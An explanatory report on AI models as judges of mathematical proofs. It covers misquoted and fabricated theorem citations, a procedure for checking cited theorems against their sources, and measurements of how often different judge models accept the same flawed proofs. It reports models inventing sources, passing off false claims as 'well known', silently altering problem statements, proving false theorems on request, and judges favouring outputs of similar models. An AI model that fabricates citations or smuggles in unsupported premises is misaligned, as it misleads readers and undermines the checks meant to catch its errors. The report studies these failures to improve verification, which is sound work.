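The types can overlap. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced the "quoted theorem" in the first row when it had to prove an inequality about maps between four-dimensional boxes. It attributed a nearly identical statement to a numbered proposition in an earlier paper by the problem's author, then trivially derived the answer from it. The paper exists but contains no such proposition.

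The "everywhere" error was harder to see. The task was to show that a random process has at most one long-run distribution. The same model cited a real kind of result about such processes, but stated that it holds everywhere instead of almost everywhere. "Almost everywhere" allows exceptions on a set of measure zero, and ruling out those exceptions was the hard part of the problem. The model called the stronger property the key point of its solution. The referees thought a non-expert would have trouble locating the error.

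Models can misquote definitions too. One solution to a problem about von Neumann algebras used an invented definition of the property it had to prove, and cited a paper written before anyone had defined that property as generally as the problem required. The rest of the argument therefore had nothing to do with the problem.

### Why judges miss misquotations

A judge mostly checks whether each step follows from the ones before it, and step 2 of the topology proof does follow from the statement it quotes. In Barkallah and colleagues' module-by-module method, each check explicitly treats the results a module uses as true. Another check covers the lemmas the proof itself establishes, but a quoted theorem comes without a proof to check.

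Barkallah and colleagues added web search to address this gap when judging the First Proof solutions, but the plain judge also had web search, so their comparison doesn't show how much it helped.

A judge without web access has to compare the quotation with its memory of the theorem. That memory may lack a condition because textbooks often state assumptions once at the start of a chapter, and mathematicians leave them out when everyone present knows that the spaces are compact and Hausdorff. The model's training text will then include many correct arguments that state the theorem without the condition. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would take an experiment on theorem statements.

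*Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) tested whether models remember who wrote academic papers and found more errors for papers with fewer citations, with a correlation of about −0.48 in computer science. If memory for theorems follows the same pattern, judges will be least reliable on the specialised lemmas that research proofs often depend on. This evidence is indirect, however, because remembering a list of names is a different task from remembering the conditions of a theorem.

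The judge may also have learned the same wrong version of a theorem as the proof's author. It will then accept the statement because it is familiar, and running the judge again is unlikely to catch the error.

### How often citations are wrong

Abouzaid and colleagues report that referees found citations that were wrong, invented or did not support the claim in at least 12 of the 39 solutions. Yet all four systems had been prompted to cite carefully, and the three harnesses also tried to check their citations, according to Moskowitz in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*.

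Three of the 12 solutions needed only minor revisions. One of the three credited a smooth Möbius band to an author whose construction is less smooth, but the fix was easy because another paper contains the right result. The referees judged that the other nine needed major revisions or were beyond repair, though not always because of the citation. The count is per solution, so it doesn't give the share of individual citations that were wrong.

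First Proof describes citation in the third batch, from October 2026, as substantially improved, but judges the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions. ProofCouncil, a harness built mainly on the same model, had adequate citations in seven of ten. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) notes that both systems had web search turned on, so access to the literature alone didn't solve the problem.

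Inadequate citation is a broader fault than misquotation, because it includes failing to credit earlier work. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) explains that the referees scored attribution separately from correctness. GPT-6 Astra answered seven problems correctly, so at least three of its correct solutions had inadequate citations. We therefore can't infer from the figure of four out of ten how many proofs failed because of a misquoted theorem.

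*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that uses several models in separate roles to write and check research proofs. While building it, the team saw faults in "a high percentage" of the citations that strong models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced without a separate citation check. The faults included invented theorem statements, wrong attributions, dead web addresses and sources that didn't contain the result. The team gives no count, so this is an experienced group's impression rather than a measured rate.

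They also tested QED on two probability problems with parts of it removed. Without a rule requiring exact theorem statements, the model misstated a theorem in some attempts and then applied it where it didn't hold. Without the citation check, one attempt relied on a theorem that appeared only in unpublished research notes. Two problems can show that these failures occur, but not how often.

### Theorems with no citation at all

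A proof can also call a false statement "well known" and give no source. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, call this premise smuggling. They distinguish it from citation fabrication, where the model invents a source or cites a real one for something it doesn't contain. Their taxonomy also includes solving a different problem without saying so, and proving something piece by piece without showing that the pieces fit together. They based the taxonomy on mathematicians' comments on failed solutions from First Proof's first batch.

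To study the first two types, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee had Gemini 2.5 Flash write eight proofs for three of those problems, and all eight proofs were wrong. A program extracted the citations and searched for them on arXiv, accepting a match if an author's surname appeared in the top three results or at least half of the title's words matched. It matched 16 of the 22 citations, including one that gave an author the wrong initials. They couldn't confirm that any of the other six were invented. A match showed only that a similar paper seemed to exist, not that it contained the theorem.

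Human readers found at least one important unjustified claim in each of the eight proofs. One proof stated as a fundamental result that two probability measures were equivalent, but they are not equivalent in three dimensions, and the problem depended on exactly that point. A similar claim in the topology example would be "it is well known that a continuous bijection is a homeomorphism". A program that only checks references would have nothing to look up in such a claim.

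They built a second check for such claims. It searches for phrases like "standard argument" or "well known", then uses another model to judge whether the sentence makes an important claim without support. All five claims it reported were real faults, but they came from only four of the eight proofs.

The search for suspicious wording missed four of the eight proofs. In those four, the model had used a formula or theorem outside the setting where it holds, without any telltale phrase. For example, one proof applied a theorem about integrals to an integral with an extra feature that the theorem doesn't cover. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee estimate that comparing each named theorem's conditions with the proof would have caught three of the four. The 50% detection rate is very rough because it comes from only eight proofs by one fairly weak model, but the misses show that searching for suspicious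 wording isn't enough.

### Accepting a statement because someone presents it as true

A judge that doesn't remember a theorem could still test whether the quoted statement is plausible, for example by looking for a counterexample. Experiments with false statements suggest that models often don't do this unprompted.

For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) took problems from 2025 competitions and had GPT-5 Mini change each statement into a plausible but false one, using the official solution as a guide. After an IMO medallist reviewed the changes, 501 problems remained. In one, the original task was to prove that a polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered task was to prove that it has none. The team then asked models to prove the false statements.

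GPT-5 produced a supposed proof of a false theorem 28.5% of the time, the lowest rate of the 11 models, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did so 70.1% of the time. On problems that required a proof, GPT-5's rate was 20.8% if it had solved the original version and 47.2% if it hadn't. A judge may therefore be most likely to accept a false theorem in mathematics it can't do itself, although this experiment tested provers, not judges.

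The models had not necessarily learned the false statements as facts. When asked to prove the opposite of each one, the small model Qwen3-4B correctly attempted to do so in 97.7% of cases. Its answers largely followed whatever the request presented as true, and a proof that presents a false theorem as a standard fact may affect a judge in a similar way.

When two Qwen3 models each wrote four answers and picked the best one in a tournament, their rates of proving false statements fell by only 5.3 and 8.4 percentage points. Better choices among the same answers would have lowered the rates much further, so the models must often have picked a false proof over an honest response. Telling DeepSeek-V3.1 to check the statement before proving it lowered its rate by much more, 34.4 points.

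These results are now old. Results on BrokenArXiv, the collection of refuted research claims in *Beyond Benchmarks*, show how much the best models have improved. In 168 responses to the August 2026 problems, GPT-6 Astra never claimed to have proved a false statement. It recognised that the statement was false in 77 responses and said it couldn't prove the statement in the other 91.

Both responses are honest for a prover, but a judge needs to determine whether a quoted theorem is false, and failing to prove it doesn't show that. GPT-6 Astra identified the falsehood in 46% of its responses. It would probably do much better on misquoted textbook theorems, since many of the false claims it was given were conjectures that mathematicians had only just disproved.

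Other current models are less reliable. BrokenArXiv gives three points for saying that a statement is false, two for admitting failure or openly changing the statement, one for changing it silently, and none for claiming to prove it. A model that always admitted failure would score 66.7%. On the October problems, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 80.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 77.8%, but Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 58.0% and Gemini 4 Argon 39.8%.

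Models sometimes added an assumption and described it as standard. A judge that does this when checking a quoted theorem could read "a continuous bijection is a homeomorphism", supply the missing compactness condition, and pass a proof in which the space isn't compact.

### Looking up each theorem

The remedy is to take the theorem's wording from its source instead of the judge's memory. The procedure has four steps.

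1. **Extract.** List every result and definition that the proof uses without proving it, including anything it calls standard, classical or well known. Record the statement as the proof uses it, the source it gives, and the line where it is used.
2. **Retrieve.** Open the source and copy the theorem word for word. Copy any assumptions from the start of the chapter as well, along with the definitions of the terms.
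3. **Match.** Compare the conditions one by one with what the proof has established. Then check that the theorem's conclusion is at least as strong as the one the proof uses.
4. **Decide.** If a condition has no match, or nobody can find the theorem, fail the proof as written. The author can then add the missing argument or a better source.

For the topology proof, the third step gives this table.

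| What the source requires | What the proof provides | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| f is continuous | Step 1 | Yes |
| f is a bijection | Step 1 | Yes |
| The domain is compact | Nothing, and [0, 1) is not compact | No |
| The target is Hausdorff | The circle lies in the plane | Yes |

The proof fails on the third row, even if the judge had never heard of the half-open interval as a counterexample.

QED uses a similar procedure. The prover has to give each theorem's exact statement and location and explain why its conditions hold. A separate model then checks that the web address works, the title and authors are right, the theorem is at the stated location, the wording matches, and the conditions hold. QED checks the reasoning line by line only if the citations and the proof's overall structure pass. *TCSAlgBench* also compares cited statements with their sources before grading. Three model runs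 then vote on the proof, but they receive only the problem and a rewritten proof, so they rely on the earlier comparison to catch misquotations.

In one set of QED runs, the verifier passed 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts accepted all 17. The false-positive rate of zero that An and colleagues report is the share of passed proofs that were wrong, not the share of flawed proofs that passed. Even if the 17 proofs were independent, the result would be compatible with one in six passed proofs being wrong. Several of the 17 probably concern the same project, since QED solved only five of its 18 projects. The result also reflects all of QED's checks together, so it can't show what the citation check contributes.

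The number of theorems to look up may be manageable. Jenne and colleagues counted an average of 3.3 citations in their models' first attempts to settle conjectures, not counting facts used without explicit reference. They barred web search in later attempts, and they suggest that a model may be less likely to include a citation it can't check. A strict citation check could also lead a prover without web access to leave out the source and call the theorem well known, so the first step has to cover those claims too.

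### When looking it up doesn't work

If the source is behind a paywall, the judge may rely on its memory or on someone's summary, which the procedure was meant to prevent. It should instead report the theorem as unchecked, so that a person with library access can look it up.

The source may also be wrong. Barkallah and colleagues tested judges on 100 papers, all of which contained errors that their authors later corrected. A proof could quote a false lemma word for word from one of the early versions and pass every comparison with the source. Looking for later versions and published corrections reduces this risk but doesn't help with errors that nobody has found.

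Some results have no source because they are folklore, meaning that specialists know them but nobody has written down a proof. The unsupported claim about matroids in First Proof resembled folklore a little, because the referees thought it was probably true. Failing the solution as written was reasonable, but the same rule will fail some correct proofs whose authors rely on what their colleagues know. Asking for a proof of the folklore result is safer than accepting it, though it takes more work.

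A proof and the theorem it quotes may also use the same word with different meanings. French textbooks often include the Hausdorff condition in the definition of "compact", while English ones usually don't. A theorem about compact spaces from a French book may therefore not apply to a space that an English-speaking author correctly calls compact. Conversely, a judge that requires identical wording will wrongly reject a proof's use of a special case or an equivalent form of a theorem. Checking whether a theorem's conditions hold can also be as hard as any other step in the proof.

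### Do different models misquote the same theorems?

One problem in First Proof was to determine when a weighted average of biased coin flips has a certain chance of reaching its mean. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and UCLA's harness, which uses the same model, both relied on one lemma comparing weighted and unweighted sums and another giving an estimate for the unweighted case. Both attributed these lemmas to papers that don't seem to contain them. The referees found a counterexample to UCLA's version of the comparison, and even a slightly weaker version of ChatGPT's would settle a form of an open conjecture.

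This could be a false memory that the two systems share because they use the same model. It could also be that they chose the same strategy, which needed those two lemmas whether or not anyone had proved them. ProofCouncil, which also ran mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, took a different approach and produced a partly novel solution that needed only minor revisions.

Abouzaid and colleagues, An and colleagues, and Banerjee and Bhattacharjee all looked for misquoted theorems in proofs, but none of them separately studied misquotation as an error that a proof's author and its judge share. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that a judge will accept a misquoted theorem because it learned the same wrong version, but this effect has not been measured.

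Researchers could test directly for shared errors by asking models from several families to state the conditions of a few hundred theorems from memory. They could then count how often two models leave out the same condition, and compare that count with the number expected from the models' separate error rates if their errors were independent. They could also put the faulty statements into otherwise sound proofs to see whether a model acting as judge is more likely to accept the misstatements it made itself.

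## Measuring whether two models miss the same errors

A second judge helps only if it catches errors that the first misses, and the judges' separate error rates don't show how often that happens. In the test by Kong and colleagues, for example, Intern-S2-Preview-35B may have accepted all 112 of the flawed proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted, or none of them. The two models missed similar kinds of error (faulty reasoning accounted for 66% of GPT-5.5's false acceptances and 61% of Intern's), but possibly in entirely different proofs.

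### Why raw agreement misleads

Counting how often two judges give the same verdict seems a natural way to compare them. But accurate judges agree mostly because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that two models with 90% accuracy agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. With yes-or-no verdicts they also agree whenever both are wrong, so the expected agreement is

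0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

Two models that guess at random would agree only 50% of the time, although their errors are just as unrelated.

Suppose judge A accepts 20% of flawed proofs and judge B accepts 15%. On 1,000 flawed proofs, their verdicts might look like this:

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | 73 | 127 | 200 |
| **A rejects** | 77 | 723 | 800 |
| **Total** | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

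The judges agree on 796 proofs, but they would agree on 710 even if their errors were unrelated. The 73 flawed proofs that both judges accept matter to anyone who trusts a proof because both judges passed it. If the errors were unrelated, there would be only 30 such proofs.

### Correcting for chance agreement

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions that both get wrong. If a question has three wrong options, choosing among them at random gives a rate of one third, while models on one leaderboard reached about 60%. This measure works for multiple-choice questions but not for pass or fail verdicts, because two judges that are both wrong about a proof must have given the same verdict. It could still be used to compare where judges locate errors, for example whether two judges that reject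 a correct proof blame the same step.

Error consistency, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) used to compare image classifiers with people, does work for verdicts. It measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the judges reach:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

For judges A and B, this is (0.796 − 0.71) ÷ (1 − 0.71), or about 0.30. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) explain in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, for two judges with the same error rate, a value of 0.30 would result if one copied 30% of its verdicts from the other and made the rest independently. This interpretation is less exact when the error rates differ, and the value then can't reach 1. If one judge is perfect, the value is 0 however many errors the other makes.

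Goel and colleagues extend error consistency with a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement). It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer. If one model gives an option 49% and another gives it 51%, they therefore count as similar, even though their final answers differ. For yes-or-no verdicts without probabilities, CAPA equals error consistency.

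The simplest measure is the ordinary correlation between the two judges' errors, usually written ρ. Each judge gets a 1 for every flawed proof it accepts and a 0 for every one it doesn't, and ρ is the correlation between the two lists. When the judges' error rates are equal, ρ is the same as error consistency, and for judges A and B it is also about 0.30. Its main advantage is that it can be used directly to calculate the share of flawed proofs that both judges accept.

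### The false agreement formula

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call it false agreement when two models accept the same false claim. For judges of proofs, it means that both accept the same flawed proof. If the judges accept flawed proofs at rates p₁ and p₂, the definition of correlation gives

ρ = (false agreement − p₁p₂) ÷ √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

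The top of the fraction is how much more often both judges err than they would with unrelated errors. The bottom is the product of the standard deviations of the two lists of zeros and ones. Rearranging gives

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For error rates of 20% and 15% and a correlation of 0.3, this is

0.20 × 0.15 + 0.3 × √(0.20 × 0.80 × 0.15 × 0.85) = 3.0% + 4.3% = 7.3%

Someone who assumed independent errors would expect 3% and so underestimate the problem by more than half.

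False agreement can't exceed the smaller error rate, because any flawed proof that both judges accept is one that the better judge accepts. Here the limit is 15%. Gorbett and colleagues also calculate the share of the better judge's errors that the other judge exposes by disagreeing:

1 − false agreement ÷ smaller error rate = 1 − 7.3 ÷ 15 = 51%

Judge A therefore catches about half of judge B's errors. With independent errors it would catch 80%.

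The overlap also has a lower limit. If the two error rates add up to more than 100%, the share of items that both models get wrong is at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. In Kong and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62.1% of the flawed proofs and GPT-OSS-120B accepted 61.3%, so at least 23% of the flawed proofs must have been accepted by both.

A positive correlation between two models' errors doesn't show that shared training data caused it. Suppose half of the flawed proofs are easy to judge and half are hard. Two judges each accept 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones, and their errors are independent within each half. Each judge then accepts 20% of all the flawed proofs, and 6.25% are accepted by both, instead of the 4% expected if their errors were independent overall. The correlation is 0.14 only because some proofs are harder to judge than others.

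Mistaken or debatable labels can have the same effect, because two judges that are both right will then appear to make the same error. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a specialised judging model. It lists four possible causes: shared training, overly literal reading, unstated grading conventions and disagreement among the human raters. It says that these can't be distinguished using its data.

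### Two models judging the same claims

In November 2026, Gorbett and colleagues measured false agreement among 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The models judged claims from five datasets: simple facts, answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, inferences from short texts, answers to questions about a passage, and descriptions of film reviews as positive or negative. This gave 498 combinations of model pair and dataset.

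They read each model's verdict from the probability it assigned to "Yes" when asked whether the claim was true. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true.

At first, pairs of models both accepted 30.2% of the false claims, largely because many models tend to say yes. Gorbett and colleagues then raised the threshold for a yes until each model accepted as many claims as its probe did. This false agreement fell to 13.3%, compared with 9.1% for the probes. Nearly all of the probes' advantage came from better accuracy. Independent errors alone would produce false agreement on 9.3% of the false claims for the models' answers and 5.4% for the probes. Correlation between errors added 4.0 and 3.7 percentage points, respectively.

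The share of false claims among those both models accept is more relevant to someone relying on their agreement. With the same adjustment, this share for the median pair of models was between 8% and 37% on the three datasets with longer texts and below 3% on simple facts. The test used pairs of claims with exactly one true claim in each, so half of all claims were false. As with a single judge's passes, the share would differ with another mix of claims.

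### Finding shared errors without labels

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to establish a minimum without this information, by giving both models pairs of opposite claims. One of their examples is:

- Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two.
- Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two.

Exactly one of these two claims is true, so a model that accepts both is wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, and we can tell this without doing the arithmetic.

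Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In six of those 10, both models also accept the true claim. False agreement is then 10%, and the contradictions prove that it is at least 6%.

The method can't detect a shared error if both models wrongly accept "larger" and reject "smaller". Their answers are consistent, so we can't distinguish them from two correct answers without knowing the truth. The method also can't count a case where one model accepts both claims and the other accepts only the false one, because the claim they both accept could be the true one.

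With the adjustment for saying yes too often, the method found between 30% and 78% of the models' false agreement, depending on the dataset. On the three datasets with longer texts, it proved that at least 2–11% of what the median pair jointly accepted was false. The proven minimum can be close to zero for a model that rarely contradicts itself, even if that model shares many errors with another, so the method is least informative for the most consistent judges.

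Estimating error rates from agreement alone is riskier. A well-known method from 1979 does so by assuming that judges err independently of each other on true claims, and likewise on false ones. Gorbett and colleagues used it to estimate an upper limit on false agreement, but the measured value exceeded this limit for 51 of 78 model pairs on film reviews. The estimate was too low because the method treated shared errors as evidence that the models were right.

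A detector was also trained to find the false claims among those that two probes accepted. It ranked a random false claim above a random true one 82% of the time on familiar datasets, but only about 65% of the time on new ones. Using one model's internal activity worked as well as using both, so the detector seems to detect each model's own errors rather than anything specific to their agreement.

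### Why pairing different families changed so little

People often choose a second judge from another model family, hoping it will make different errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with the probes, not with the models' written answers. For one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but false agreement was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. For the other type, the correlation was 0.42 within families and 0.35 across them, while false agreement was slightly higher across families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

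For judges with error rates of 20% and 15%, the formula gives a drop in false agreement from 8.1% to 6.7% when the correlation falls from 0.36 to 0.26. The drop is limited because the 3% that comes from independent errors stays the same. If the less correlated judge has an error rate of 20% instead of 15%, false agreement is 8.2%, slightly above the original 8.1%.

Something similar affected the original comparison. Two of the five families had only one model each, and these models were less accurate than average and appeared only in mixed pairs. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, false agreement on the second type of probe was 8.4% both within and across families. On the first type, it was still higher within families (9.8%) than across them (8.9%), but the difference was not statistically significant among models of similar size. False agreement for individual pairs ranged from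 0.5% to 29%, so measuring a particular pair is much more useful than knowing whether its models are related.

Choosing the pair with the lowest correlation can also lead to more false agreement. On simple facts, that pair had a false agreement rate of 4.9%, compared with 0.6% for the best pair, because the least correlated models were also less accurate.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a similarly weak family effect when 15 small models estimated numerical quantities. Different models' errors correlated at about 0.65 by robust measures, and the correlation was not distinguishably higher for models from the same family.

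### How far this applies to proofs

The models in Gorbett and colleagues' study gave one-word answers about fixed, mostly short claims, without reasoning first. A model judging proofs usually reasons at length about a long argument, so its error rates and correlations could be quite different from those in this study, although the formula still holds.

They also studied two models judging the same claims rather than one model judging another's work, where errors may be more closely related. While building QED, An and colleagues noticed that a model often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs, even when it checked them in a separate call, but they didn't measure how often.

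Studies of other tasks have found substantial overlap too. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had models look for 150 planted errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. In one comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 errors, GPT-5.4 found 64, and both missed the same 65. If their misses were independent, we would expect both to miss about 54, so the correlation is about 0.31. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between two judges was 0.39.

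*A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) estimates an even larger overlap, with pairs of models failing the same test items at about 84% of the maximum rate their separate error rates allow. For judges A and B, that would mean a false agreement rate of 12.5% instead of 7.3%.

### What little has been measured on proofs

Very few studies report which proofs two judges both get wrong. The clearest evidence comes from Grayzel, whose three cheap judges all accepted the same 45 flawed proofs in IMO-GradingBench. The judges disagreed with the human verdicts on 127, 158 and 199 of the 1,000 proofs. Even if every one of those disagreements were a false acceptance, independent errors would lead all three judges to accept only about

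127 × 158 × 199 ÷ 715² = 8

of the same flawed proofs. This assumes that 71.5% of the 1,000 proofs are flawed, as in Grayzel's smaller sample. The true overlap is therefore far greater than chance, but much of it may come from near misses and the restricted choice of grades, not from shared training. The judges didn't share all their errors either, since requiring all three to accept a proof made a pass more reliable.

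Ospanov and colleagues compared the grades 14 models gave to their human-made olympiad solutions. With a reference solution and marking scheme, the models' grades had an average correlation of 0.50 with the human grades and 0.64 with each other. If the models' errors were unrelated, the correlation between two models would be about 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25. In blind grading, the correlation between models was 0.44, where unrelated errors would give about 0.15. These calculations are rough because they use averages from a small test, but they suggest the models deviate from human grades in similar ways.

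The remaining evidence is more limited. *Theoria* (2026) compares a step-by-step checker with two judges that read whole solutions. It concludes that no pair of methods failed on the same problem. But 4–5% of the answers that the checker and a judge both accepted were wrong, so they must have shared some errors. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), ordinary judges repeatedly rejected some of the same correct proofs across runs, though the test included only 11 correct proofs.

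Which errors a model misses also depends on its prompt. Naik and colleagues found 12 prompts that together led GPT-OSS-120B to identify all but 3 of 140 errors, although no single prompt came close. The correlation between two models' missed errors may therefore change when their prompts change.

### Measuring a particular pair of judges

Measuring false agreement requires both judges' verdicts on the same large set of flawed proofs. With only 100, judges A and B would usually accept 3 to 13 of the same proofs. Judges with the same error rates but independent errors would usually accept 0 to 7 of the same proofs, so 5 shared acceptances would fit either case.

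Klein and colleagues recommend estimating the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a new sample of the same size from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculating the measure each time. The middle 95% of the results forms a 95% confidence interval. In their simulations, the interval for error consistency was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items, and wider for judges that were almost always right or wrong.

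Technical failures can make judges look more alike than they are. In an example from *Viva La Vida* (2026), a system for writing and checking proofs, verifiers built on Gemini and GPT rejected a proof while a call to Claude failed. The system recorded the failed call as a rejection, so its log showed three judges in agreement. Song found and excluded 14 failed reviews that had originally been counted as reviews with no findings. Each would have added five missed errors to the reviewing model's record.

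## Choosing a judge trained differently from the author

People who set up a check often avoid the model that wrote the proof, and preferably every model from the same developer. The reasoning behind this usually concerns training data:

1. Language models learn some of their errors from the text they train on.
2. Different models train on much of the same text.
3. Models with overlapping data therefore tend to make the same errors.
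4. A judge whose data overlap with the author's will therefore miss many of the author's errors.

For example, the author and the judge may both have learned the false statement "a continuous bijection is a homeomorphism" from the same lecture notes.

All four steps are plausible, but some have much stronger evidence than others. Models can also make the same errors for reasons unrelated to their training data.

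### Learning errors from text

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) tested the first step by training very small models on text in which half of the answers were wrong. When all the wrong answers followed a single false rule, a model with 3.5 million parameters preferred the correct answer to the false one 47% of the time, about the same as chance. When the wrong answers followed ten competing rules, it preferred the correct answer 90% of the time.

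However, the model gave the correct answers less of the total probability with ten false rules (39%) than with one (48%). With ten, the remaining probability was spread over many different wrong answers, so each of them was less likely than the correct one.

A model therefore learns a consistent error, such as a condition that authors routinely leave out of a theorem, more easily than unrelated slips, such as miscalculations in individual papers. If larger models behave in the same way, shared data should matter most for misquoted theorems and common misconceptions, and less for a missing case in an argument that appears in no training text.

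### How much training data overlaps

Developers of leading models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't calculate how much of it two models share. Some overlap is almost certain, because all of these developers draw on the public internet and the number of textbooks on any subject is limited.

Developers can also train one model on another's output. DeepSeek made its smaller R1 models by training Qwen and Llama models, from Alibaba and Meta, on text written by the full R1 model. The output can also be labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examines the Decider, a judging model that Perplexity built on a Qwen model. The Decider's published training code uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to label artificial examples, so someone who chose the Decider to avoid Alibaba and OpenAI would still be using a judge built with models from both.

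Models from different developers can also be closely related. Kim and colleagues compared Google's text-unicorn with palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer. Both models were wrong on about 22% of the questions in one large test, and they chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

Two models trained on separate documents could still learn the same misconception if it appears in both sets. A judge trained on different data helps catch an error only if its data are correct on that point.

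### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim and colleagues ran the largest test of the third step in 2025. They used existing answers to multiple-choice questions from 349 models on Hugging Face's public leaderboard and 71 on Stanford's, called HELM. They estimated how agreement on wrong answers varied with the characteristics of each pair of models.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer when both models are wrong | 42% | 60% |
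| Expected if they chose wrong answers at random | 13% | 33% |
| Increase if the models share a developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Increase if they share a base architecture | 7.6 points | not tested |
| Increase if both are more accurate than average by one standard deviation | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

Almost every pair of models agreed more often than chance would predict. On HELM, the models' accuracy affected agreement much more than whether they had the same developer. Two highly accurate models from competing companies may therefore make more similar mistakes than two less accurate models from one company. This makes it harder to choose a judge, because the most accurate models would otherwise be the best candidates.

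The study doesn't show that training data caused the agreement. Kim and colleagues had no measure of what each model was trained on, and a model's developer and architecture are only rough substitutes. Accurate models may also agree because the questions they still get wrong have a particularly tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key.

Later studies of newer models also found shared errors but have similar problems. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) gave 46 difficult science questions to GPT-4.1 and three Claude models. All four models got six of the questions wrong, and GPT-4.1 and Claude were often confident in the same wrong answers. However, one of the main comparisons used only 12 questions and was not statistically significant. The study lists shared training, common misconceptions and flawed questions as possible explanations.

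*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These correlations are weaker evidence of shared blind spots than they appear, because forecasting errors correlate even between forecasters who have nothing in common. The error is the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If two forecasters both give every event a probability of around 50%, their errors will both be near −0.5 when it happens and near +0.5 when it doesn't. Their errors will correlate almost perfectly because both are calculated from the same outcomes.

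### Judges accept more from models that resemble them

The fourth step is about judges rather than models answering the same questions. Goel and colleagues tested it with nine judges and 39 other models on 8,707 questions from many subjects. The models answered each question twice, once as multiple choice and once in their own words. The multiple-choice answers showed how similar each model's mistakes were to the judge's. The judge then marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without seeing a reference answer.

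Goel and colleagues found that all nine of their judges gave higher scores to models more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explained part of this, because good models resemble good judges and also deserve higher scores. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the small Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51% to the small Qwen's 41%.

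A judge's score includes both the correct and the wrong answers it accepts, so this experiment doesn't directly show that judges miss more errors in answers from models similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes had become more similar as the models became more capable, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' results.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, looked at wrong answers separately. They had models solve problems from nine test sets and then judge each other's solutions. For 12 of the models, they also measured how similar the solutions were in meaning. Judges accepted more of a solver's wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more similar, both for models from the same family and for models from different families.

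They summarise a judge's usefulness with a quantity called verifier gain:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

If a model answers 60% of problems correctly, and 75% of the answers the judge accepts are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points. For the newer reasoning models, the gain was largest when the judge came from a different family, smaller when it was another model from the same family, and smallest when a model judged itself.

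Judges also helped more with mathematics and logic than with questions that rely on remembered facts. Lu and colleagues suggest that checking a fact requires the same knowledge as answering the question. A proof relies on both inference and remembered facts, so a second model may be better at catching a bad inference than a misremembered theorem.

Lu and colleagues' model families don't correspond neatly to training data, however. They count a base model and its further-trained version as separate families, although both share the same pre-training text. They also separate the smaller DeepSeek-R1 models from the Qwen and Llama models they were built on. The advantage of a judge from another family therefore can't be attributed simply to different pre-training data.

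### Favouring an author and missing the same errors

Three different effects can make a judge too generous to a related model, and people often treat them as one.

| Effect | What happens |
|---|---|
| Self-preference | The judge favours its own output, perhaps because of its style |
| Preference leakage | The judge favours a model that learned from data produced by the judge or a relative of it |
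| Shared blind spot | The judge overlooks an error that it tends to make itself |

Self-preference can make a judge accept more proofs, whether correct or flawed, while a shared blind spot makes it accept more flawed proofs only. Measuring the acceptance rates for correct and flawed proofs in the same set can therefore help to distinguish the two effects. It would also help to take a flawed proof that the judge accepted and rewrite it in another model's style without changing the mathematics. If the judge then rejects the proof, the style was probably affecting its verdict.

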